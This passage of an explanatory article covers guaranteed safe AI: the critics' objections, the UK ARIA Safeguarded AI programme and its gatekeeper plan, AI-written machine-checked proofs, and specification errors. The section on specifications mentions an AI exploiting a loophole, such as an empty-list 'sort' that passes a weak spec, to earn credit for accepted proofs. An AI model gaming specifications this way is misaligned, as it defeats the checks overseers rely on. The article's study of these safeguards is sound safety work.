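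The reply to these critics concedes that guaranteed safe AI is unsuited to chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and to problems that depend on how individual people act. It recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and software, where engineers have good models and can define dangerous states without defining everything people value. It also points out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires people to write them down so that others can challenge them.

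Dickson also argued that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole body. The reply proposes a cautious test that avoids this simulation. A machine could refuse to make a virus unless a model shows that none of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The test is a clever simplification, but it also supports the critics, because it covers only one way of causing harm and a virus that destroys crops could pass it.

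The defenders have the better argument where engineers already understand the system and can monitor it, as with the tank, but the critics do when an AI acts freely among people, which is the kind of AI that most fears of catastrophe concern. In either case, the proof is only one part of the evidence that a safety case needs.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a research programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led it from its launch in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control real systems, such as power grids, with mathematical safety guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper.

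In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had dropped an £18 million part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although projects from the first round continued, including one that has modelled supply chains for medicines.

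Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

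This retreat from the original ambition is sensible, since the critics' objections are weakest for software. That is because a programming language has exact rules, and the world model can be little more than those rules. The programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can make a powerful AI safe to use in the physical world.

### When AI writes the proofs

Engineers have long been able to verify software with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The part that does the checking can be small enough for people to examine closely, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, showed that this works for real software. But people had to write such proofs largely by hand, which made them too expensive for most projects.

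AI changes the work of proving properties of a neural network more than it changes most safety work, because software can check a proof even if its author is unreliable. If an AI writes 1,000 faulty proofs and one valid one, the proof checker accepts only the valid one. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so computing time can replace much of the expert labour.

The same division between finding and checking applies to some physical systems. Suppose a controller halves an error x at every step. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the error shrinks toward zero. Finding such a function for a complicated system can be very difficult, but checking it is usually much easier. Ammann expects AI to do the searching while a small, trusted program does the checking.

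AI can also build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and had no penalties. The underlying problem is still hard, because a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases. People design software in parts that a proof can be structured around, while a trained network may have millions of units with no such structure. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would expose errors like those they penalised this year.

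Making proofs easier does not reduce the work of writing specifications. Suppose a verified program takes 100 days of work, 10 for the specification and 90 for the proof. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the total falls to 11 days, and the specification accounts for 91% of it. Even if the proof took no time, the program would still take 10 days, a tenth of the original total. Ammann makes a similar point about trust, arguing that as proving gets easier, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

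Specifications are easy to get wrong. Someone who wants a program to sort a list might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Giving an AI credit for any accepted proof rewards it for exploiting such loopholes.

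AI can also help find loopholes in a specification. Before anyone writes the sorting program, people could use a model to discover that an empty list would satisfy the specification, then decide whether they intended that. A model can also translate a plain description into formal language, but someone then has to check that the translation means what they wanted. ARIA is funding work on tools for writing and reviewing specifications, and on ways for the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. These tasks are harder to automate than proofs because no program can check whether a specification captures what people want.

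Katz and colleagues had already run into this problem in the ACAS Xu study. They tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It could in 35 of the 36 networks tested, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The researchers reported that this was later judged acceptable, so the specification had been too strict. Even with a faster solver, someone who understood the purpose of the system would still have had to decide whether the 35 counterexamples mattered.
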